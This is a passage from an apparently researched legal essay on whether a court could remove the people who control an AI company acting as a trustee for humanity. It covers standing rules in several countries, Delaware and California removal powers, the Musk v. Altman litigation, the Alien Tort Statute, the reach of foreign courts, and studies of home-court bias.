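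*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied similar reasoning to a claim against a company. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. A federal statute let consumers sue over careless record-keeping, but the Supreme Court allowed damages on that ground only to the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to outside businesses. The Court found that the others had suffered no concrete harm, even though the agency had breached the statute. So if Congress passed a law letting everyone on Earth sue a disloyal AI trustee, federal judges would still ask each claimant how the disloyalty had harmed them.

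Some widely shared injuries still qualify. In 1998 the Court let voters sue over information about political spending that the law arguably entitled them to see, even though other voters lacked it too. A person might therefore have standing if the trustee promised them a service and then refused to provide it, but probably not if they objected only to the trustee's disloyalty. State courts can also set looser standing rules than federal courts.

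The European Union's courts have a stricter test for people who challenge a decision that the EU has addressed to someone else. In the 1963 case that set the test, Plaumann, a fruit importer in Hamburg, challenged the European Commission's refusal to let West Germany charge a lower duty on clementines. The judges held that Plaumann had to show that the refusal affected the company because of its own peculiar qualities, or because of circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. Plaumann failed the test because anyone could start importing clementines.

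People like the Kenyan teacher have already failed this test. Families from several European countries, Kenya and Fiji asked the EU courts to order deeper cuts in emissions, and in 2021 the Court of Justice refused to hear their case. Climate change affected each of them differently, but the judges held that this did not set any of them apart in the way *Plaumann* required. Oddly, the more people an act harms, the harder the test makes it for any of them to challenge it. The test would probably defeat the teacher too if she went to Luxembourg to challenge a European Commission decision not to act against an AI trustee.

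Charity law has long dealt with beneficiaries who are too numerous to sue, usually by leaving enforcement to an attorney general. Many American courts make an exception for people with a "special interest" in the charity. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), elderly widows in Washington sued to stop trustees from closing a home for poor widows and selling the building. The court let the case proceed because the women belonged to a small, clearly defined group and the plan threatened the trust's existence, not just its daily management. English judges similarly ask whether the claimant's interest is materially greater than, or different from, that of ordinary members of the public.

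Removing an AI trustee would be at least as important as closing a home for widows. But humanity is not a small group, and when the whole public is the beneficiary, hardly anyone has a greater interest than an ordinary member of the public. The exception might cover employees with a role in the trust, or hospitals that the trustee had promised an AI system. Some American courts also consider whether the attorney general is willing and able to act, which would help a claimant if that official were protecting a national champion.

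### Countries where anyone may sue

Courts in the Philippines, India and Kenya hear public-interest claims from people who have suffered no special injury. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of Filipino children, represented by their parents, asked the courts to cancel logging licences that covered much of the country's remaining rainforest. A trial judge dismissed the claim, partly because the children had not shown a specific legal right. The Supreme Court revived it, relying on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthy environment, and held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. The ruling did not itself cancel any licences. It sent the case back for a trial, which never took place.

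Around 1980, Indian courts began to relax their rules on who can sue, to help people too poor or powerless to bring a claim themselves. Any member of the public acting in good faith can sue on their behalf, and judges have sometimes accepted a letter as enough to start a case.

Kenya's 2010 constitution lets anyone go to court in the public interest over a threat to constitutional rights, so the teacher would have the most permissive rules on standing at home. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear a case against Meta, the Californian owner of Facebook, over posts that had allegedly fuelled violence in Ethiopia. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-rights group, brought the case. Getting an order to replace a foreign company's directors would be much harder than bringing a claim against the company.

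### The case for keeping claimants out

Rules on standing exist partly to prevent a flood of claims. If eight billion people could each demand a trustee's removal, the trustee might spend more time in court than running the trust, and winning one case would not stop the next claimant from suing. States have so far brought few cases to protect common interests. Jackson and Paddeu name only five at the ICJ since 2009, though they describe the number as increasing. But governments have diplomatic reasons not to sue each other that private claimants do not share.

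Another objection is that judges would end up governing. A trustee for all humanity would have to decide, for example, whether to use its computing power for medicine or farming, and when a powerful model was safe to release. People who disliked a decision could present it as a breach of trust. In *Lujan*, the majority warned that letting anyone sue to make officials obey the law would transfer responsibility for enforcing it from the president to the courts. Tim Eicke, the British judge who dissented in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, thought the Strasbourg court had gone beyond its proper role.

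The concern is sound, but strict standing rules are a poor way to address it because they also exclude people with a clear case of serious wrongdoing. Courts that supervise ordinary trusts instead limit what they review. They generally defer to a trustee's judgment and remove a trustee only for grave reasons. A court for AI trustees could accept more claimants if it applied a similarly narrow test for removal.

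The claimant may also have bad motives. A rival company could sue to weaken a competitor, as OpenAI says Elon Musk has done, or a hostile government could sue to slow another country's AI programme. A careless claimant could lose a good case, and the trustee would then argue that the matter was closed for everybody.

A public advocate, an official who sues for all the beneficiaries, could bring the claim. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court has a comparable role and can start an investigation without a request from a government or a victim, although judges must then authorise it. If only the advocate could sue, pressure on one official could prevent every claim, which is a good reason to let others apply if the advocate refuses to act.

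Courts can require claimants to get permission to proceed, known as leave. In England, a person who wants judicial review of a government decision needs the court's permission and a sufficient interest in the matter. In 1994 the High Court allowed the World Development Movement, a campaign group with no financial stake, to challenge British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The judges considered the importance of the issue, the group's expertise and the likelihood that no other responsible challenger would come forward. They ruled the aid unlawful. A court could sensibly consider the same factors in a claim against an AI trustee, which would let it reject a rival's weak case early.

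Representative bodies could also combine many similar complaints, but they have to represent a specific group of people. In 2021 a Dutch court considered a climate claim by Milieudefensie and other campaign groups against the oil company Shell. It refused to let them sue on behalf of the world's population, because climate change would affect people in different places at very different times and in different ways. It let them represent residents of the Netherlands, but rejected one group, ActionAid, for not sufficiently promoting those residents' interests. An appeal court overturned the resulting order against Shell in 2024, for reasons unrelated to standing.

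The Dutch ruling is probably the closest any court has come to considering a claim against a company on behalf of all humanity, and it suggests that judges will doubt whether humanity has a single interest. People would disagree even more about an AI trustee than about emissions, since some would want rapid access to its systems and others would want it to slow down. A body that wanted to represent everyone would do better with a complaint that nearly all beneficiaries share, such as that the trustee used the systems to enrich itself.

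Leave, meaning the court's permission to bring a claim, is the most useful of these devices because it works with any type of claimant. Letting anyone sue without leave would be dangerous when the remedy is removal, which disrupts a trust more than damages do. Strict limits on who can sue would be worse, because a trustee that wronged everyone equally might never face a claim.

### People not yet born

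Future people could not speak for themselves in a claim against an AI trustee. Neither can unborn beneficiaries of family trusts such as Jacob Letterstedt's, so courts in many countries can appoint someone to represent them. Under an English statute of 1958, a judge can also approve changes to a trust on their behalf, but generally only if the changes benefit them.

Public law is less settled. In *Oposa*, the Philippine Supreme Court let children sue on behalf of later generations, and it has since adopted rules that let any Filipino citizen do so in environmental cases. One of its judges, Marvic Leonen, criticised the idea in a 2014 case about an American warship that had run aground on a protected reef. He worried that a self-appointed representative could lose, and that the judgment would then bind people who had never chosen that representative. He would have allowed such claims only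 where they rested on an existing legal right, nobody in the represented group could have a conflicting interest, and a catastrophe was so close that protection was needed immediately.

A claim that an AI trustee was about to cause a disaster might meet Leonen's conditions. A dispute about how to share AI's benefits would not, because the interests of living and future people can conflict. Someone who is ill today may accept a risky AI system for the chance of a cure, while people born a century from now would share the risk but gain less from having the system sooner.

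In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Strasbourg court said that states owe their duties under the Convention to people who are alive now. It still accepted claims from associations, partly because future generations would bear a growing burden from climate change and could not take part in today's decisions. In its 2021 climate decision, Germany's Constitutional Court let young people sue on their own behalf, because weak climate targets would restrict their freedom when they were older. That approach would cover a child who might live under a disloyal trustee for eighty years, but not anyone born after the case.

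A permanent official could represent future people without relying on volunteers. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews how well public bodies consider the long term. Those bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot dismiss the people who run them. An official who represented future people against an AI trustee would need at least the right to bring a case and enough independence from living voters to oppose them when they were willing to take a risk that would fall mainly on their descendants.

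## Could a national court remove the people who control an AI company?

Yes, a court in the company's home state can remove its directors in some circumstances, which no existing international court can do. Elon Musk asked a federal court in California to remove two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. In May 2026 the judge dismissed his case because he had sued too late. She did not decide whether the two men had betrayed OpenAI's mission, or whether she could have removed them if they had.

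### Where the power comes from

A company exists only because some state's law created it, and the same law determines who may run it. Shareholders normally choose and dismiss the directors, and judges intervene only in limited cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's statute lets its Court of Chancery remove a director, but only after the director has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties, or found in an earlier case to have been disloyal to the company. The company, or a stockholder acting for it, must then bring a new case and show that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. This test is a poor fit for an AI trustee because it depends on harm to the company, and a director who enriched the company at humanity's expense might not have harmed it.

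Delaware's Court of Chancery can also put somebody new in charge of a company that its owners cannot run. In 2015 it appointed a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation business, because the two founders could not agree on anything important. The court acted to end a deadlock between owners, not to protect outsiders.

Charity law offers broader grounds. Under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, a judge can remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and can bar them from re-election. Judges can also rely on equity, the body of rules, including trust law, that English courts developed to supplement the ordinary law, as the Privy Council did when it removed Jacob Letterstedt's trustee.

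Courts have used these powers even over very wealthy trusts. The Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii worth several billion dollars, supports schools for Hawaiian children. In May 1999, one judge permanently removed a trustee whom two fellow trustees had sued. The next day, another judge provisionally removed three more trustees, after the federal tax authorities had threatened to end the trust's tax exemption.

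Normally, only the courts of a company's home state can remove or appoint its directors. If judges in several countries could each appoint them, nobody would know who could sign contracts for the company. American courts therefore apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about a company's internal affairs. Delaware treats anyone who becomes a director of a Delaware company as accepting its courts' jurisdiction over their conduct in that role. In the European Union, only the courts where a company has its seat can rule on whether its internal decisions, such as a vote to appoint a director, are valid.

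A British court can ban an unfit director from running any company for up to fifteen years. Such a ban could apply to the directors of Google DeepMind in London, but its American parent would choose their replacements.

### Musk's claim

Musk sued OpenAI twice in 2024, so press accounts give different dates. He filed the first suit in a state court in San Francisco at the end of February and withdrew it in June. He filed the case that went to trial, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court on 5 August. It eventually contained 26 claims, and the defendants included Microsoft and California's attorney general, whom Musk had tried to recruit as a fellow plaintiff.

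Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. He had given OpenAI more than $44 million in its early years by the judge's figure, or $38 million according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that his gifts created a trust because he made them on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and develop AI for the public. He said Altman and Brockman breached that trust by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

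No document set out the terms of the gifts, so Musk relied on emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders to start a company of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But other emails suggested that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

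Musk asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused because she considered it "a toss-up" whether the emails had created a trust (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). She added that if they had, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. OpenAI's incorporation papers stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

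In the order, the judge also discussed whether a donor may sue at all. The traditional American rule is that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and the second edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, follows it. Under the third edition, the person who created the trust can sue. The judge followed the newer approach, but only for that motion. She dismissed Musk's separate claim about self-dealing because California's statute allows only certain people to bring one, such as a charity's current directors and officers or someone the attorney general has authorised. In May 2025 she also dismissed the claims he had brought on the non-profit's behalf.

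Musk could therefore continue his lawsuit only because he had given OpenAI money. Nearly all the beneficiaries of an AI trustee will have given it nothing, so even a final ruling in favour of donors would not have helped them.

### The request to remove Altman and Brockman

Musk added removal to his requested remedies only shortly before the trial. In January 2026 he asked that the non-profit pay him a sum that OpenAI put at more than $100 billion. On 7 April, in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), he said he would ask the judge to remove Altman from the non-profit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. He now wanted any money to go to the non-profit. He also wanted the court to reverse the October 2025 restructuring and to supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising.

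OpenAI (2026) objected three days later that Musk had never mentioned removal before and had no evidence to support it. It also argued that he had no right to request it. Section 5223 lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and Musk was none of these. He had cited two earlier cases to show that removal was a common remedy, but California's attorney general had brought both.

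That argument is fairly strong for Altman's seat on the non-profit's board. It is weaker for the two men's jobs at the company, because section 5223 covers directors, not officers. It is also not obvious that a Californian statute governs the board of a Delaware non-profit. If Musk had proved that a charitable trust existed, he could have asked the judge to use her equitable powers instead. The dismissal left all of this undecided.

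OpenAI said that a judge could not sensibly supervise it by reviewing every product release and business deal for years. Removing and replacing a trustee avoids that difficulty, because the judge can leave future decisions to the successor. But the judge would have to find a successor who could run the company and whom its investors and employees would accept.

### The trial and the dismissal

Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense) and, against Microsoft, helping with the breach.

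The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April and lasted three weeks. Musk testified on three days, telling the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI's side replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, his own company. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also testified.

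An advisory jury of nine heard the case. On 18 May the jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

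The verdict form covered only the time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*. The jurors never considered whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it, so their verdict did not determine whether Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong.

The filing dates decided the case. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 claim could not rest on harm from before August 2021. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cutoffs of August 2021 for that claim and August 2022 and November 2021 for the others. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, before any of these cutoffs. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk’s allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, the judge had earlier refused to end the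 case on this ground without a trial, because Musk's claims would have been within the limit if his account of events was correct.

Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has appealed. The appeal reported in July 2026 was xAI's, in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's prospects look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also doubted he could succeed. Even if Musk won, the appeals court would probably send the case back for a decision on the breach, and nobody would be removed before that decision.

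Time limits would also cause problems for other claims against an AI trustee. A trustee can drift from its mission over several years through steps that each seem defensible. A claimant who sues early may be unable to prove a breach, while one who waits for better evidence may lose the right to sue. A limit of a few years makes sense for claims about money, because people eventually need to know that a transaction can no longer be challenged. It makes less sense for removal, which concerns whether the trustee should stay in charge from now on. The terms of an AI trust could exempt removal claims from any time limit.

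The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the public's usual enforcers, and they can sue without having donated or been injured themselves. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, while Musk had three. But both officials approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so challenging it later would be awkward. They also face political risks. Hawaii's senate refused the state's attorney general a second term about a week before judges removed the Bishop Estate trustees she had investigated.

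### Reasons to refuse a claim for all humanity

Even if the teacher in Nairobi has standing, an American judge could decline to decide whether to replace the directors of the Californian company that reserves its diagnostic AI for its investors' clinics.

Under the political question doctrine, American federal courts leave a dispute to Congress or the president if the Constitution gives the decision to one of them, or if judges have no workable standard to apply. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped federal courts from hearing complaints that politicians had drawn electoral districts to favour their own party, because it saw no reliable way to decide how much favouritism was too much. Federal courts would probably also refuse to hear a claim that directors had failed to do what was best for humanity, but they would not refuse a claim that the directors had sold the company's models to themselves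 at a tenth of the market price, since judges decide such cases regularly.

Foreign policy can also make a case political. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim against Caterpillar over bulldozers that Israeli forces had used to demolish Palestinian homes. One had killed an American protester, Rachel Corrie. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so the judges thought they could not condemn the sale without condemning the government's decision to fund it. An AI company could make a similar argument if the US government paid for the systems it supplied to American allies.

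The US government can also keep evidence out of court by claiming that it contains state secrets, even if the defendant is a private company. Five men who said that the CIA had flown them abroad for torture sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for planning the flights. The government joined the case to claim that the evidence was secret, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit by six votes to five. If an AI company did secret work for the military, the government might end a removal case in the same way.

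Judges have to take much of what the government says about the need for secrecy on trust, which is risky. The Supreme Court established the modern state secrets privilege in 1953, when it let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment on board.

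*Forum non conveniens*, Latin for "an unsuitable court", lets a judge dismiss a case that a court elsewhere could hear more conveniently. In 1986 a New York judge used it to send the victims of the Bhopal disaster to the courts of India, where a gas leak from a plant owned by Union Carbide's subsidiary had killed thousands of people. The AI company might argue that the Nairobi teacher should sue in Kenya. This should be the easiest objection for her to answer, because the company's directors and records are in California and no Kenyan judge could replace its board.

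If the trustee is a foreign state, an American court can hear the case only under an exception to that state's immunity. The most promising exception covers commercial activity, which might include selling AI services but probably not deciding which citizens may use a government system. Under international law, a state keeps its immunity even for grave wrongs. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting its courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. A foreign government that directly owns most of a company's shares can usually claim immunity for the company too.

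A judge would have more power over a trustee that was the judge's own government. The United States allows many lawsuits against itself that seek a court order rather than money, so a court might overturn a decision about how the government used its AI, but it could not appoint a different government. Since 1867 the Supreme Court has refused to issue injunctions that control how a president carries out official duties, and only Congress can remove a president, by impeachment.

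### The Alien Tort Statute

For about forty years, foreigners who accused a company of violating international law had another way to sue it in American courts. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Almost nobody used it until 1980, when a New York court let a Paraguayan family sue a policeman from their country for torturing a relative to death. Lawyers then began using it against companies.

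The Supreme Court has gradually closed this route:

- In *Kiobel* (2013), about oil companies accused of helping Nigeria's government commit abuses, it held that the statute does not cover conduct outside the United States.
- In *Jesner* (2018), about a Jordanian bank accused of financing terrorism, it ruled out claims against foreign companies.
- In *Nestlé* (2021), about child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, it held that general corporate decisions in the United States did not connect a claim closely enough to the country.

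In the latest case, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, sued Cisco in 2011. They alleged that its engineers in California had helped build a surveillance system that China used to find and torture believers. Cisco denies this. Cisco is American and much of the work allegedly took place in the United States, so the case avoided some of the earlier obstacles.

The claimants still lost, by six votes to three, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* in June 2026. The statute gives courts jurisdiction but doesn't give anybody a right to sue. In *Sosa* (2004), the justices had suggested that judges might create such a right for a few very serious violations. In *Cisco* they ruled that judges may not, because only Congress can create new rights to sue and because these cases interfere with foreign policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the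 set of cases in which a court could safely create one "a null set". She left open claims for three wrongs that lawyers already recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. The law firm Debevoise also reads the decision as overruling *Sosa* in *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026). The majority replied that it was giving up very little, since the Court had never created a right to sue under the statute. But some companies had paid millions of dollars to settle claims under the statute, so it had more practical effect than the Court's record suggests.

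This loss limits the removal of an AI trustee less than it might seem, because claimants used the Alien Tort Statute mainly to seek damages, and international law does not yet recognise a duty to hold AI for humanity that a company could violate. *Cisco* also does not affect claims under state charity, company and contract law, the laws that let judges dismiss directors. The decision would matter most if countries agreed on such a duty by treaty. Foreigners could not then use the statute to enforce it in American courts, so Congress would have to pass a law that let them sue.

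### What a foreign court could do

A court outside the home state has power over whatever the company has in the court's territory, such as offices, bank accounts, data centres and customers. It can also replace the directors of a subsidiary formed under local law. But the parent company would keep its own directors and the models, and it could close the subsidiary.

Losing access to a large market can change a company's behaviour. In August 2024 a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, Alexandre de Moraes, blocked Musk's social network X nationwide. X had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in Brazil. The court also froze money belonging to Starlink, another of Musk's businesses. X came back in October after blocking the accounts, appointing a representative and paying fines of about $5 million. Musk still controlled the company, and the court had not tried to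 change that.

A foreign court might go further and ban an AI trustee's products until its directors resigned. This would pressure the directors but not remove them, because the company could leave the market instead. The ban would also deprive people in that country of the AI's benefits, even though they are among the beneficiaries the court is trying to help.

If a foreign judge declared the directors removed, the order would take effect in the company's home state only if courts there chose to recognise it. The United States has no treaty that requires this. California and Delaware have adopted a uniform statute on foreign judgments, but it covers only orders to pay money and excludes fines and penalties. An American judge could recognise other foreign orders out of comity, a principle of respect between legal systems, but would be very unlikely to recognise one that replaced an American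 company's board.

Courts in California have resisted foreign orders much milder than removing the people who control a company. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove from its worldwide search results a company accused of copying a Canadian firm's products. A few months later a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to recognise many of each other's civil judgments. It has applied between the EU and Ukraine since 2023 and to the United Kingdom since 2025. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Ratification might not help, because the convention excludes disputes about the validity of decisions by a company's governing bodies, and a dispute over who its directors are could easily fall within that exclusion.

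A Russian attempt to replace the directors of a Dutch company shows how such an order can fail. In 2006 a Russian court declared the oil company Yukos bankrupt, and the official who took control of it dismissed the directors of one of its Dutch subsidiaries. The directors challenged him in the Dutch courts, which found that the bankruptcy had resulted from an unfair process in Russia and refused to recognise his authority. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that result in January 2019, more than twelve years after the dismissals.

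## Do national courts favour their own country's companies?

The Dutch judges who protected the dismissed directors in the Yukos case had good reasons to distrust the Russian court, but a Russian could have suspected them of favouring a Dutch company. A foreigner who wants to replace the directors of a Californian AI company has a similar worry, because normally only American courts can do it, and the judges may not want their country to lose control of the technology.

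Researchers disagree about whether American courts are prejudiced against foreigners. In a case to remove an AI trustee, prejudice is probably a smaller danger than honest judges who accept the government's claim that national security requires the directors to stay.

### Prejudice, deference and changed laws

A court can favour a home company through prejudice, when a judge or juror prefers a party because of its nationality. In 1995 a lawyer in Mississippi told jurors that his client, Jerry O'Keefe, had "fought for his country" and would now "stand up for America" against Loewen, a Canadian funeral company. The businesses in dispute were worth about $8.5 million, and the jury awarded O'Keefe $500 million. *The Home Court Advantage in International Corporate Litigation* (Bhattacharya, Galpin and Haslem, 2006) uses the case to introduce its statistics.

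A judge without any such prejudice may still defer to the government on national security. If ministers say that a ruling against a company would endanger the country, the judge may feel unqualified to disagree.

A legislature can also change the law to protect a company, sometimes while a case is under way. The judge then applies the new law, and the company wins even though the court is fair.

Nearly all the statistical research concerns prejudice, because researchers can count who wins and where the parties come from.

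### Why foreigners might win more often in a biased court

In 1996 the law professors Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg published a study of more than 90,000 civil cases in US federal courts. Whytock (2023) reports in *Sticky Beliefs About Transnational Litigation* that foreigners in the study won 63% of their cases against Americans. Foreigners still had an advantage after the two professors controlled for other factors.

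Clermont and Eisenberg thought that foreigners expected prejudice and disliked litigating far from home, so they settled or dropped most disputes and persisted only with their strongest cases. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the cases that reach judgment are not a fair sample of all disputes. Clermont and Eisenberg therefore did not conclude that American judges preferred foreigners.

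An invented example shows that win rates can be misleading. Suppose foreigners have 100 claims against American companies, of which 40 are strong and 60 are borderline. A fair court upholds all the strong claims and half of the borderline ones, so the foreigners win 70%. A biased court also upholds the strong claims but only a quarter of the borderline ones, so they win 55%. If the foreigners expect the bias and bring only their strong claims, they win 100%. Their win rate is then higher in the biased court than in the fair one, even though they have given up 30 claims that the fair court would have upheld.

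If fear of prejudice drives the win rates, the rates should change when foreigners become more or less afraid. In *Xenophilia or Xenophobia in U.S. Courts?*, Clermont and Eisenberg (2007) found that the success rates of foreign and American plaintiffs had converged by 2001. After the September 11 attacks, when foreigners may have been more reluctant to sue in the United States, they did relatively better for a while, and then the rates began to converge again.

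This pattern fits the theory, but Clermont and Eisenberg inferred the foreigners' fears from events and did not measure them. They concluded that the figures show neither prejudice against foreigners nor favouritism towards them. Their theory also means that a high win rate for foreigners does not show that the courts are fair.

### Patent juries

The selection problem is easier to study with patents, because the US government publishes how many patents foreigners hold. Nobody knows how many contracts foreigners sign in the United States, so the number of contract claims they decide not to bring is also unknown.

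*Xenophobia in American Courts* (Moore, 2003) examined all 4,247 patent cases that ended in federal trial courts in 1999 and 2000. When one side was American and the other foreign, the American side won 64% of jury trials but only 44% of cases decided by judges. Moore argued that weak cases could not explain foreigners' losses before juries, since weak cases should have lost before judges too. Foreigners received about 45% of American patents but brought only 13% of the lawsuits, which suggests that they sued mainly over their best patents.

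Few of those cases went to trial, and the jury figure is based on 36 claims. Moore therefore added patent trials from 1990 to 2000, which gave her 127 jury trials between an American and a foreign party. The American side won 72% of them. American patent holders won 88% of their jury trials against foreign companies, while foreign patent holders won 46% of theirs against American companies.

That is a large difference, but comparing judges with juries is not a controlled experiment. A foreign patent holder can avoid a jury by giving up damages and asking only for an order to stop the infringement, so the two groups of cases may differ in ways that Moore could not measure. She also disclosed that a law firm she consulted for had sponsored the research.

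Even if jurors are as prejudiced as Moore believes, their prejudice would matter little for an AI trustee, because a judge alone traditionally decides whether to remove a trustee. Delaware's Court of Chancery sits without a jury, and the jury in *Musk v. Altman* was only advisory.

Jurors may also dislike large companies more than they dislike foreigners. In *Populism and Patents*, Moore (2007) found that individuals won 74% of patent jury trials against corporations. A wealthy AI company that had broken a promise to humanity might get little sympathy from a jury in its own city.

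### Share prices

Bhattacharya and his co-authors looked for home bias in the stock market. They studied 2,361 American and 715 foreign publicly traded companies that were sued in US federal courts between 1995 and 2000. The cases were about competition law, contracts, employment, patents or dangerous products.

The study estimated how each company's shares would normally have moved with the market, then compared this with how they actually moved from the day before the lawsuit to three days after it. The median loss was $366,000 for American companies and $930,000 for foreign ones. Investors apparently expected a lawsuit in an American court to hurt a foreign company more than an American one.

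Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested whether investors were right. Judges dismissed cases against American and foreign companies at similar rates, and both groups settled about equally often. But American companies were more likely to win cases that went to judgment. In their statistical model, an American company had a 78% chance of winning a product-liability case in 2000, compared with 63% for a foreign company.

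The obvious objection is another selection effect. Suing a foreign company is expensive and collecting the money can be difficult, so people may sue only when they have an especially strong claim. One test of this idea used foreign companies whose shares also traded in the United States. Collecting from those companies should be easier, so if the objection were right, plaintiffs would also bring weaker claims against them, and they would win more often than other foreign companies. The researchers found no such difference, but still said only that they could not rule out a home advantage.

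They were right to be cautious, because the simple counts in their paper are much less striking than the model's predictions. Only 81 of the cases against foreign companies ended in a win or a loss. In product-liability cases, foreign and American defendants won the same share, 87.5%. Outside patent cases, foreign companies won about 84% of their judgments and American companies about 83%. The difference in the model therefore depends heavily on patent cases and on adjustments for factors such as company size and profits.

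Bhattacharya and colleagues found that American companies had an advantage before judges but not before juries, which also conflicts with Moore's finding of prejudice among jurors but not among judges. Differences in the kinds of case might explain the conflict, but so might a weak or unstable effect.

### A larger study of judges

The largest of these patent studies also suggests that judges favour American companies. *Economic nationalism and the home court advantage* (Choudhury, Jandhyala and Nandkumar, 2025) analysed 58,754 patent disputes in US federal trial courts between 1983 and 2016. American companies did better than foreign ones, both as patent holders and as challengers.

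*Domestic firms win more court battles than foreign firms, research finds*, BlueSky Education's press release about the study, reports that American patent holders were 10% more likely to succeed against foreign companies than against other American companies. Foreign patent holders were 14% less likely to win against American challengers than against foreign ones. Comparing the same type of patent holder against different opponents reduces the risk that differences in patent quality explain the result, but it doesn't remove the effect of the parties' decisions about which disputes to settle.

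Choudhury and colleagues also found more nationalistic language in rulings involving foreign companies. Conservative judges were more likely to favour American companies, while liberal judges tended to be more neutral, according to the Indian School of Business's *Why Domestic Companies Win More Lawsuits in Local Courts* (2025).

If a disadvantage of this size also affected claims to remove an AI trustee, it could decide a close case but would probably not save a trustee that had clearly enriched itself. The effect may also differ outside patent law. In a 2009 study of cross-border injury claims, Whytock found no sign that American judges favoured American parties when choosing which country's law to apply, but he reports evidence of bias in decisions about whether to send a case to a foreign court. That decision would be one of the first obstacles for the teacher in Nairobi.

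The claimant's country may matter too. *Nationality Backlash* (2026) distinguishes a general preference for domestic companies from hostility towards companies based in a particular rival country. If the same distinction applies to claimants, a Chinese university might have more trouble in an American court than a Canadian university with the same evidence. The studies that only separate Americans from foreigners would average the Chinese and Canadian results together.

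### Chinese courts

In China, the traditional complaint has been that courts favour companies from their own city or province, a practice known as local protectionism. Local governments long controlled the courts' budgets and strongly influenced judges' careers, so a judge who ruled against a major local employer could suffer for it. Since 2014 the national government has moved some of this control to the provinces and created specialised intellectual-property courts in several large cities.

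Foreigners may do better in ordinary Chinese cases than the courts' reputation suggests. The legal scholar Renjun Bian examined Chinese patent judgments from 2014 and found that foreign patent holders won more often than Chinese ones. But this could be the selection effect that Clermont and Eisenberg described, since a foreign company that distrusts Chinese courts may sue only when it is almost certain to win.

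Courts may treat a case against a national champion very differently from an ordinary one. In 2020 China's Supreme People's Court ordered Conversant, a patent company based in Luxembourg, not to enforce a German judgment against the telecoms company Huawei. Conversant would have been fined one million yuan for each day it disobeyed. Courts in Britain and the United States also sometimes order parties not to pursue a case abroad, so the order does not by itself prove favouritism.

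A more serious problem for a claimant is that Chinese judges work under the leadership of the Communist Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. If the party wanted the directors of an AI company to stay, a Chinese judge would be very unlikely to remove them, even if foreigners often win patent cases there.

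### When judges accept the government's word

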